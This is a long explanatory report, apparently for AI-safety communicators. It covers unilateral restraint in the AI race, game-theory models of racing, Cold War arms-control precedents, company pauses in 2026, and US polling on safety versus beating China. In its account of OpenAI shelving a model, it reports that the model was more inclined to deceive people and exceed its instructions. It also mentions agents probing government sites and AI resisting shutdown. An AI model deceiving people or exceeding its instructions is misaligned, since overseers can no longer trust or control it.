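A developer that drops out may also lose its influence. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and others copy it to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He thinks this works best for a company in the lead, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. He also calls current models "an almost endless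 gold mine of insight" for safety research, which suggests that a company could do useful work for some time without building a more powerful model, though it might not be able to keep paying its researchers.

A country that holds back would risk its security. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against other AI, so a country that falls behind could be less protected against cyberattacks. The counterargument is that an AI system doesn't protect its owner if the owner can't control it.

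It is also hard to check whether a rival has really stopped. Liu Xiaojie's *OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks* (Yicai, 2026, in Chinese) reports that OpenAI's pause in August led some commenters to wonder whether companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders could not tell the difference.

Checking whether rivals comply is a problem only for conditional restraint, because a developer that stops unilaterally doesn't need to check anything. Companies may be able to solve it. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some bank supervisors have at banks. It is much harder to imagine China and the United States letting each other's inspectors work inside their laboratories.

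### Two models of the same race

Whether stopping helps depends partly on how the risks from different developers combine. Suppose developer A is fairly careful, and its AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Developer B is less careful, and its AI has a 25% chance.

In the first model, each developer adds its own danger, so the world is safe only if both avoid disaster. If the two risks are independent, the chance of that is 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675, which makes the total risk 32.5%. If A stops, the risk falls to B's 25%.

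In the second model, only the first to finish matters, perhaps because the first superintelligence would decide what happens to any others. Say A would win 70% of the time. The risk is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25% = 14.5%. If A drops out, B is certain to win and the risk rises to 25%.

| Model | Both race | A stops, B doesn't change | Stopping helps if B's risk ends up below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer adds its own danger | 32.5% | 25% | 32.5% |
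| Only the first to finish matters | 14.5% | 25% | 14.5% |

The last column shows how much depends on B's response. In the first model, A's decision to stop helps even if B becomes somewhat more reckless, but in the second it helps only if B becomes much safer. B might become safer if it was cutting corners only to beat A. The time gained could also help, since B would probably use a better safety method if somebody found one before it finished.

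People who disagree about restraint often have different models in mind without saying so. The first fits dangers that each company can cause separately, such as escaped agents or stolen models. The second fits a sudden takeover, but it makes the large assumption that if A wins with a safe AI, something will stop B from finishing a dangerous one a year later. A might defend everyone with its AI or force B to stop. If it can do neither, B is still a danger and the first model applies.

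The second model also depends on A estimating its own risk correctly. If A's real risk is 20% rather than 10%, the risk with both racing is 21.5%, and A lowers the risk by only 3.5 percentage points by staying in the race, instead of 10.5. If A is as dangerous as B, staying in the race doesn't lower the risk at all.

A can also slow down without stopping. Suppose A spends extra time on safety, which halves its own risk to 5% but makes it less likely to finish first. In the second model, this lowers the overall risk as long as A's chance of winning stays above 52.5%, the point at which the risk is again 14.5% (0.525 × 5% + 0.475 × 25%). Someone who fully accepts the race argument can therefore still favour slowing down a little if A starts far enough ahead.

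### Racing to the Precipice

In both of these models, B's risk is a fixed number. But in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman let developers choose their own safety level. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it, each team has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take time. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster hurts everyone equally.

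In the most hostile version, each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. If everyone also knows everyone's capability, a team that is behind has nothing to lose by dropping safety to zero, so it does. The leader's safety level is then limited by the size of its lead. If A has a capability of 0.9 and B has 0.7, A can choose a safety level just under 0.2 and still finish first, which leaves about an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.6, the chance would be about 40%.

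If A drops out and B has no other competitor, B has no reason to skimp on safety, so the danger disappears. If there is a third team, C, with a capability of 0.2, B leads by 0.5 and the chance of disaster is about 50%, which is better than before A left. But if C's capability is 0.65, B's lead is only 0.05 and the risk rises to about 95%. Whether A's departure lowers or raises the risk therefore depends on how far ahead it leaves the leading team.

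The real AI industry has several companies close together, which is the more dangerous case. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams, more hostility between them, and better information about each other's progress can all increase the danger. The finding about information seems to count against letting rivals inspect one another, but the teams in their model can't make agreements, and inspection would let each side trust the other to keep one. The model also assumes that developers know how to be safe and choose not to be. If no one knows how to control a superintelligence, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe, even a winner with unlimited time would still have to find out how.

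*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a disaster, however big, won't make everyone wait, because every player would suffer the disaster but only the first to deploy would get the benefit. For example, deploying first might be worth 1 point if all goes well, with a 20% chance, whoever deploys, of a disaster in which each side loses 10 points.

- If you deploy first, you expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points.
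- If your rival does, you expect −0.2 × 10 = −2 points.
- If neither does, you both get 0.

Going first beats coming second by 0.8 points, and the gap would still be 0.8 if the disaster meant losing 1,000 points. Yet both sides would do better if neither deployed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. In this example, one side's restraint helps only if it leads the other to hold back too, so it matters how often that has happened.

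### Three precedents from the Cold War

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stockpile without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. He said mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". His decision helped make possible the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans these weapons but has no inspectors.

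The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the programme before he moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russia didn't admit to the programme until 1992.

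Supporters and opponents of restraint can both use this story. The Soviet Union cheated for two decades, and the American example didn't convince the people it was meant to impress. But the United States lost little. Nixon's advisers had told him that biological weapons were of doubtful military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and giving them up removed the risk of an American accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. That fits the first model, in which each side adds its own danger. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence will decide everything can reasonably answer that Nixon never gave up anything so valuable.

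The nuclear cuts of 1991 went better. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and take others off its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, though the United States later complained that Russia hadn't kept all its promises. Both leaders had their own reasons to make the cuts, since the Soviet Union was falling apart and neither leader wanted its smaller warheads to go missing. Each side also kept more than enough large warheads to deter the other.

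The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a way to get this kind of response in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small concession in advance and carries it out on schedule, in a way the other side can check, inviting a response but not demanding one. If the rival responds, the next step can be bigger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side pushes back just enough to undo the gain. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to defend itself. President John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests, though they had been negotiating for years and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them all.

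Osgood's method addresses the worry about giving everything away, because each step gives up little. It suits AI best where a developer can take a step that outsiders can see, such as Amodei's offer to let evaluators into Anthropic. Rivals would learn nothing from a secret decision to train a smaller model. The method is slow, though, and Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Three precedents are also too few to show how often rivals respond, especially since none involved private companies.

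### What happened in 2026

Anthropic had made the industry's best-known unilateral promise. Its 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

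Anthropic (2026) gives a more detailed explanation in its announcement. The company writes that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It adds that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

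In place of the old promise, version 3.0 of the policy contains conditional ones. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, for as long as the lead lasts. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have catastrophic risk under control, until it has matched them. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation the whole argument is about. The second is also demanding because of the word "all". If five rivals each had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, independently of one another, the chance that all five did would be only 33%. (Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by late May.)

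Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Dropping a promise under competitive pressure makes a company's next promise less useful for winning over rivals. Yet the old policy did get the kind of response Osgood hoped for when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its publication. This doesn't show that either would have paused.

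OpenAI then paused training, although it hadn't made a comparable promise. In August it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and left its largest planned run on hold for longer. Safety also required substantial computing power, as OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much as the work being monitored. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI paused again in late September and expects to "hit pause" in future.

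Between those pauses, on 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He says this means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to check, not halting training. Anthropic committed on its own to the first of his three steps, the embedded evaluators. The second, limits on the pace of progress, needs other companies in democratic countries to take part, and the third needs China to take part. He believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

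Elon Musk and Altman said they shared Amodei's concerns. Trump did not, and said later that month that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters. But a big lead is a reason to think the country has room for some caution, as the calculation with A's slower schedule shows. His objection would be stronger if the race were close, and stronger still if he had argued that American AI is safer than Chinese AI, because in the second model winning helps only if the winner is less dangerous.

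Trump's government has not ruled out cooperation entirely. At a summit that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). At home, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei welcomed it for recommending steps similar to his own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, summarising its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

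News came on 28 September, the day before the accord, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, and it was more inclined than earlier models to deceive people and exceed its instructions. The restraint was unilateral, since OpenAI didn't ask its rivals to hold anything back, but it was also limited. OpenAI kept the underlying model for future versions, and by November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. The episode shows that a leading company can withhold a product for safety reasons and stay in business, but not what would happen if the delay lasted two years.

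Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it, because a company with a strong financial incentive to release a model can't be relied on to keep withholding it. A law that applied to every developer would remove some of that incentive.

### How the framing changes the question

Under the military framing, restraint by one side looks like disarmament. Listeners imagine their soldiers facing an enemy with better weapons, so anyone who wants their country to go first has to explain why those soldiers would still be safe. Nixon could do that when he gave up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear weapons. The case is harder to make for autonomous weapons, since armies expect them to be useful and the UN talks haven't produced a ban. Asking an army to require a human decision before each attack may be easier to defend, because the army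 can keep its drones, jammers and air defences and gives up only some speed.

Under the extinction framing, restraint can look like self-preservation. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country that declines to build one gives up a machine that would have killed its own citizens. But a rival's superintelligence would kill them too, so one country's restraint isn't enough. The proposed American ban therefore also calls for international agreements.

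The same framing can even support racing. A listener who hears that AI might kill everyone, and who trusts American companies more than Chinese ones, may conclude that the Americans had better get there first. To prevent that, a speaker has to say whether the danger comes from anyone building superintelligence or from the wrong people building it. For example:

> If nobody knows how to control this technology, being first to build it won't protect us. We should stop, and use everything we have to get China to stop too.

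The first sentence depends on a condition that many AI developers reject, so the audience will need some evidence for it. The second sentence matters because without it the speaker seems to have overlooked China.

Framing AI risk as everyday harms makes restraint look like ordinary consumer law. Countries don't wait for China before they set safety standards for cars or medicines, and few people would call a rule against chatbots encouraging suicide disarmament. Such a rule also binds foreign rivals that sell to the same customers. California's law on companion chatbots applies to any company that offers one to people in the state, so a Chinese company gains no advantage there by ignoring it.

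Under this framing, companies also have a selfish reason to be careful. Sacks told them to stop pretending that their motives for slowing down were "purely altruistic", since they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products make a damaging cyberattack possible. He meant it as a criticism, but a company that slows down to avoid being sued doesn't need a promise from its rivals first. However, consumer law applies much less to a powerful model that a company uses only internally, so anyone who asks for limits on that kind of work will still have to answer the question about China.

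## How the public weighs restraint against falling behind

Most Americans want AI to be safe, and most would also like their country to be ahead. A pollster who asks about only one of these will find plenty of support for it, so both sides of the argument about restraint can cite a poll. Asking people to choose between the two is more informative.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey that asked the public to weigh restraint against falling behind. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports one for Fox News, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports one by the polling firm Change Research. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll and a poll for the news outlet Politico each asked two relevant questions. The Politico results appear in The Express Tribune's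 *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and in a short report, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

| Poll | Date and sample | Restraint | Cost or alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | 2025, adults | Keep government rules on safety and data security | "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
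| Fox News (Balara) | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, to manage risks to the US | Rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |
| Change Research (Swartz) | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules for AI | Potentially ceding the lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, standards | Published 30 September 2026, adults | Require companies "to meet independent safety standards" | "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% for, 9% against |
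| Quinnipiac University Poll, pace | Same | Stop until someone can evaluate safety, or slow down | Two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Politico (The Express Tribune) | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Pause, because AI is already "good enough" | Continue, because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Politico (Goddard) | September 2026 | Slow down to reduce the risk | Potentially falling behind | Split |

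Swartz and Goddard describe their questions without quoting them in full, and neither gives a percentage. This is unfortunate because these two questions are the most explicit about the downside of restraint. Without percentages, readers can't tell how much the results differ, since a majority of 52% and a split of 48% to 45% would be nearly the same.

### Why the answers differ

In the Gallup question and Quinnipiac's question about standards, the only downside of safety is slower development. Someone can accept that and still expect the United States to stay ahead, either because its lead is large or because other countries will slow down too. The 80% and 86% therefore don't measure how many people would accept losing the lead.

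About 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll preferred the careful approach, even though the poll mentioned China as a reason to go fast. But that was the only way China came up, so voters could choose the careful approach without agreeing that the United States would fall behind, and few people want to oppose caution.

The Change Research and Politico polls both presented the possible loss as a consequence of restraint. Change Research found a majority for restraint and Politico found a split, perhaps because Change Research asked about stricter rules, which could mean anything from age checks to licences, while Politico asked about slowing down. Timing doesn't explain the difference very well, because Politico's poll came after the break-in at Hugging Face and only days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when people should have been more inclined towards caution.

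Both polls presented China taking the lead only as a possibility, so respondents who doubted it would happen could choose restraint without giving up much.

Many Americans also don't think the United States leads in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and only 12% said the United States was. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. A question about ceding the lead doesn't make much sense to somebody who thinks China is already ahead. Speakers who argue that a big American lead leaves room for caution also face a difficulty, because few Americans believe the country is ahead.

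Public support also depends on the remedy proposed. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported safety standards but only 30% wanted companies to stop development. Part of that difference comes from the format, since people could only support or oppose standards but had four options for the pace of development. Some of the 47% who chose slowing down might have accepted a stop if the only alternative had been to continue as before. The AI Policy Institute found a similar pattern in June. Voters preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban, but they favored a temporary ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%.

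Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, from December 2025, tested a case for building more data centres, partly to "stay competitive with countries like China", and two replies to it. One reply was to build them in a way that protects consumers and the environment and makes technology companies pay their share. Its net score (favourable minus unfavourable answers) was +44, compared with +4 for the other reply, which was to slow or stop construction. The second reply also included an attack on "tech billionaires", so the remedy may not account for the whole difference, and opinions about data centres may not carry over to AI models. Still, it looks easier to answer the point about China with conditions on building than with a call to stop.

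### Stopping while rivals continue

None of these pollsters asked whether the United States should stop completely while China continues. Quinnipiac came closest, because it asked what AI companies "in the U.S." should do. But the option that 30% chose was to stop only until someone could evaluate the systems, and it didn't mention other countries, so some respondents may have assumed that everyone would stop.

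Questions about outright bans have the same gap. Common Dreams reports that in a September survey of over 1,300 likely voters by the polling firm Data for Progress, 68% supported and 25% opposed the Sanders and Casar plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The question as reported didn't mention rivals. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for bans with three statements. Two specified a "global" ban, which would bind China too, and the third, on AI smarter than humans, didn't specify which countries it would cover.

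Unilateral restraint in its strictest form is therefore untested, and anyone who says that Americans would or wouldn't accept it is guessing.

### How much people want to lead

Opponents of restraint can cite polls on U.S. leadership in AI. In Pew's survey, 43% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) sounds much stronger. In its spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated the importance of leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10.

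The two surveys mostly agree, but they use different cutoffs. Another 34% of Pew's respondents called leadership somewhat important, which brings the total to 77%, close to RAND's 72%. Counting only the RAND respondents who answered 9 or 10 lowers its figure to about 45%, close to Pew's 43%. Roughly three-quarters of Americans think leadership matters, and a little under half think it matters a lot.

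In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Asked to choose between safety and speed, 80% wanted to keep the safety rules even if that slowed development, so at least 59% must have wanted both (79 + 80 − 100 = 59). Change Research likewise found majorities for maintaining the American lead and for slowing down China's AI. Neither survey asked what people would give up for American leadership in AI.

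Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll for a coalition of creative organisations that want limits on AI. People can support both guardrails and beating China, so the greater popularity of guardrails doesn't show which goal they would give up for the other.

National security specialists also limit the risk they would accept to win. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of those surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the most they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership. That majority includes people whose estimate exactly matched their limit, who would still accept the risk. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind *Slaughterbots*, supported the survey.

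### Republicans, Democrats and Trump voters

Republicans and Democrats have fairly similar views on AI safety but differ more on the AI race. The table adds two sources. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a poll of 1,007 likely voters from 15–16 September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives more of Politico's results by respondents' vote.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
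|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall) | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams) | 72% | 63% | 9 points |
| Pause development (Landymore) | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 points |
| American leadership is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 34% | 54% | 20 points, the other way |

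These polls had different samples, and Trump voters aren't quite the same group as Republicans, so a difference of a few points doesn't mean much. But Labow found a similar pattern in a single survey, where the parties gave about the same priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers, and differed more on competing with other countries.

Trump voters were almost evenly divided in the Politico poll, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. Yet 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, so at least 16% of Trump voters must have seen that risk and still not chosen a pause. Goddard reports that Trump voters were particularly keen to stay ahead of other countries, which could explain why. But the reason for continuing in the question about a pause was AI's benefits, so some of them may have been thinking of medicine or the economy.

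Asking for rules has a better chance with this audience. Even when Change Research brought up losing the lead to China, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In its March 2025 survey, majorities in every party preferred stricter rules at home even if those rules made American companies less competitive. TIME reported that voters in both parties had similar doubts about racing China without regulation, citing an earlier AI Policy Institute poll.

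In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of the president's handling of AI policy, while 40% approved and 18% disapproved. Only 28% thought he put safety first, although 73% said they put it first themselves.

Age divides people even more than party does. In the Pew survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over said American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. A speaker addressing older people should probably prepare more carefully for the question about China than one addressing university students.

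### What happens when a message mentions the race

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people about AI policy, raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, but 50% still preferred limits. In the polls on AI weapons, by contrast, mentioning a rival put supporters ahead of opponents.

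Everyone in that survey heard about the threat, so there was no control group. Some people may have changed their answer because they could tell the threat was supposed to matter. Others may have stuck to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which would hide part of the effect.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, describes a randomised experiment. All respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. The first argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, the second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third gave the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then rated two proposals, one to invest more in military AI even if that worsened the race, and one to cooperate with China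 even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

People weakly agreed with both proposals, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The argument for staying ahead had little effect, but the control group had also just read about an arms race, so this doesn't show that such arguments are harmless. The Musk version reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the Hawking version, which warned of the same war, had no such effect. That makes the Musk result look less dependable, unless Musk was more persuasive than Hawking. The experiment also predates ChatGPT.

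None of these studies randomly varied whether a proposal included a promise of reciprocity, such as "if China agrees to do the same". The proposal to cooperate with China comes closest, but all respondents saw the same wording. Respondents in the same report put the chance that the two countries could cooperate on aligning AI with human values at 48% on average. Gallup's respondents preferred developing AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries (42%) to developing it independently (14%), but this doesn't show whether they would support an agreement with a rival.

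There is a little evidence about public opinion in China. Lundgren and Tallberg found that, out of seven countries, agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. An American speaker can cite this against the idea that only Westerners worry about AI. But Chinese respondents who want AI regulated don't necessarily accept falling behind the United States, and their government may not do what they want.

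### What a communicator can claim

The safest claim is that large majorities of Americans want safety rules for AI even if the rules slow it down. Gallup found this in 2025 and Quinnipiac in 2026, with different wording, and in Gallup's survey it held for both parties. Support for slowing down when another country might take the lead is much more divided. A speaker could put the two together like this:

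Four in five Americans want to keep safety rules for AI, even if it develops more slowly. They are divided about slowing down if another country might get ahead.

The second sentence weakens the message a little, but an opponent who has read the Politico poll will raise the point anyway. Leaving it out also makes people more likely to turn the first sentence into "Americans would rather be safe than beat China", which only the Change Research poll supports, and only for stricter rules. Campaigners who want a complete stop can cite the 68% who backed the Sanders and Casar plan, as long as they don't present that figure as support for stopping while China continues.

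## Choosing who speaks and keeping the message accurate

People judge a warning partly by who gives it, and many of the best-known warnings about AI come from companies whose leaders the public distrusts. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% said "not so much". Only 3% said they had a lot.

People can distrust the leaders and still take their warnings seriously. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% of adults must both share that concern and distrust the leaders (73 + 74 − 100 = 47). Distrust could even add to the worry, since a dangerous technology is more frightening when you don't trust the people who control it. But distrust makes a chief executive a poor authority to quote. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did little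 to convince the conservatives in the Engagious focus groups.

### Why an AI company might warn about AI

Some people suspect that AI companies' warnings are publicity, because calling a product dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics call this "doom marketing". It also reports that Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after filing confidentially to go public.

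Some people also suspect that companies want rules that hurt their rivals. A large company can afford licences and audits more easily than a small one. In July, critics accused Anthropic of quietly lobbying for restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to the news site The State of AI.

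The usual reply is that such warnings are bad for business, since they may put off customers and invite regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on 12 June. If Anthropic's own warnings helped bring that about, they were a very costly form of publicity. Some people also make personal sacrifices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, describes Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which came about ten weeks before its shares began trading.

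A warning can't show which explanation is right, because a company could be expected to give one in either case. Anthropic has promised to "keep being honest and straightforward", but a dishonest company would say that too. A company's sacrifices are better evidence. Anthropic's suggestion in June depended on its global peers agreeing, so the company gave up nothing unless they did. The letter that AI company employees signed in July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), doesn't ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI gave up more when it shelved a model it had planned to release.

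The rules a company lobbies for are also informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with doing good things "at substantial cost". But he thinks its leaked draft of an AI bill was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law.

Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so Anthropic's share prospectus is another place to check whether the company means its public warnings. If it does, the warnings should appear there just as plainly.

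Motives can be mixed, though, and they don't settle whether the danger is real, since a company could exaggerate a real danger to sell its product. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who don't run AI companies, also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, published in September, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

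### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It notes that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement and had also published the 2023 statement that Amodei signed.

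Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the Center's charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, dropped its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

This attack is awkward to answer because it uses the company's own words. If Anthropic believes its warning, building the technology looks reckless, and if it doesn't, the warning looks like advertising. Anthropic answers with the race argument. The statement doesn't address that argument, so it may persuade people that Anthropic is inconsistent without persuading them that the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped.

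The signatories don't agree on much else. Nate Soares thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Some have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its motives should consider its critics' motives too.

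After this statement, speakers who cite Anthropic should expect someone to bring it up. They can still quote the company, as long as they treat its warning as an admission and don't vouch for the company:

> Even a company building this technology says it could escape human control. You don't have to trust the company to think outsiders should check its work.

### Experiments that change the speaker

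Experiments on AI have rarely varied the speaker. The study of AI's electricity use found almost no difference between messages from a scientist and messages from the news media. The Musk and Hawking warnings about an arms race with China differed in more than the speaker, so comparing them can't isolate the speaker's effect.

Research on other subjects offers better evidence. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. For example, some students read that an article on nuclear submarines was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across several topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, compared with 7% when they did not. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. So a trusted speaker may matter most when the audience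 has to decide something straight away, such as whether to sign a petition.

Speakers also gain credibility by arguing against their own interests. In 1966 Elaine Walster and colleagues found that a criminal who argued for giving prosecutors more power was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor. In 2018 Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found that corrections of false claims about climate change worked best when they came from Republican politicians, whose party usually plays the problem down. An AI company that warns about AI risk could benefit in the same way, but only if the audience believes the warning hurts the company, which critics of "doom marketing" deny.

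Hypocrisy has the opposite effect. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari and colleagues found that people considered climate researchers who used a lot of energy at home less credible, and were less inclined to follow their advice. The statement against Anthropic accuses the company of similar hypocrisy.

Scientists don't necessarily lose credibility by asking for a policy. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans different statements by a fictional climate scientist. The scientist's credibility stayed about the same when the statement called for action on climate change, except when it recommended more nuclear power plants. An AI researcher can therefore probably ask for safety tests without losing credibility, though a more divisive request might reduce trust somewhat.

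None of these studies compared a parent with a scientist or a company leader. A bereaved parent is well placed to describe what a chatbot said to their child, but has no special knowledge of whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off. It seems sensible to let each speaker talk about what they know.

Campaigns about AI risk should be careful about using chatbots for political outreach, because this may drive away the people they most need to keep. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study in the United States and Britain, found that outreach by AI made people who saw AI as risky more inclined to avoid the campaign in future.

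### Describing AI as if it were a person

Phrases such as "the AI decided" may not mislead people as much as critics fear. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this kind of language on 900 Americans and analyzed results from the 815 who passed a reading test (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, June 2026).

Each person read seven or eight pages about AI. Four of the five sets of texts were neutral explanations, two about large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and two about systems that recommend films or products. One version in each pair described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think", and the other used phrases like "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

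With both kinds of AI combined, 12 of the 13 measures gave evidence that human-like language made little or no difference, and the last was unclear. The results for language models alone were less certain. They were inconclusive about whether the wording affected views about loss of control or the AI system's own responsibility, the two measures that matter most to someone describing a rogue agent.

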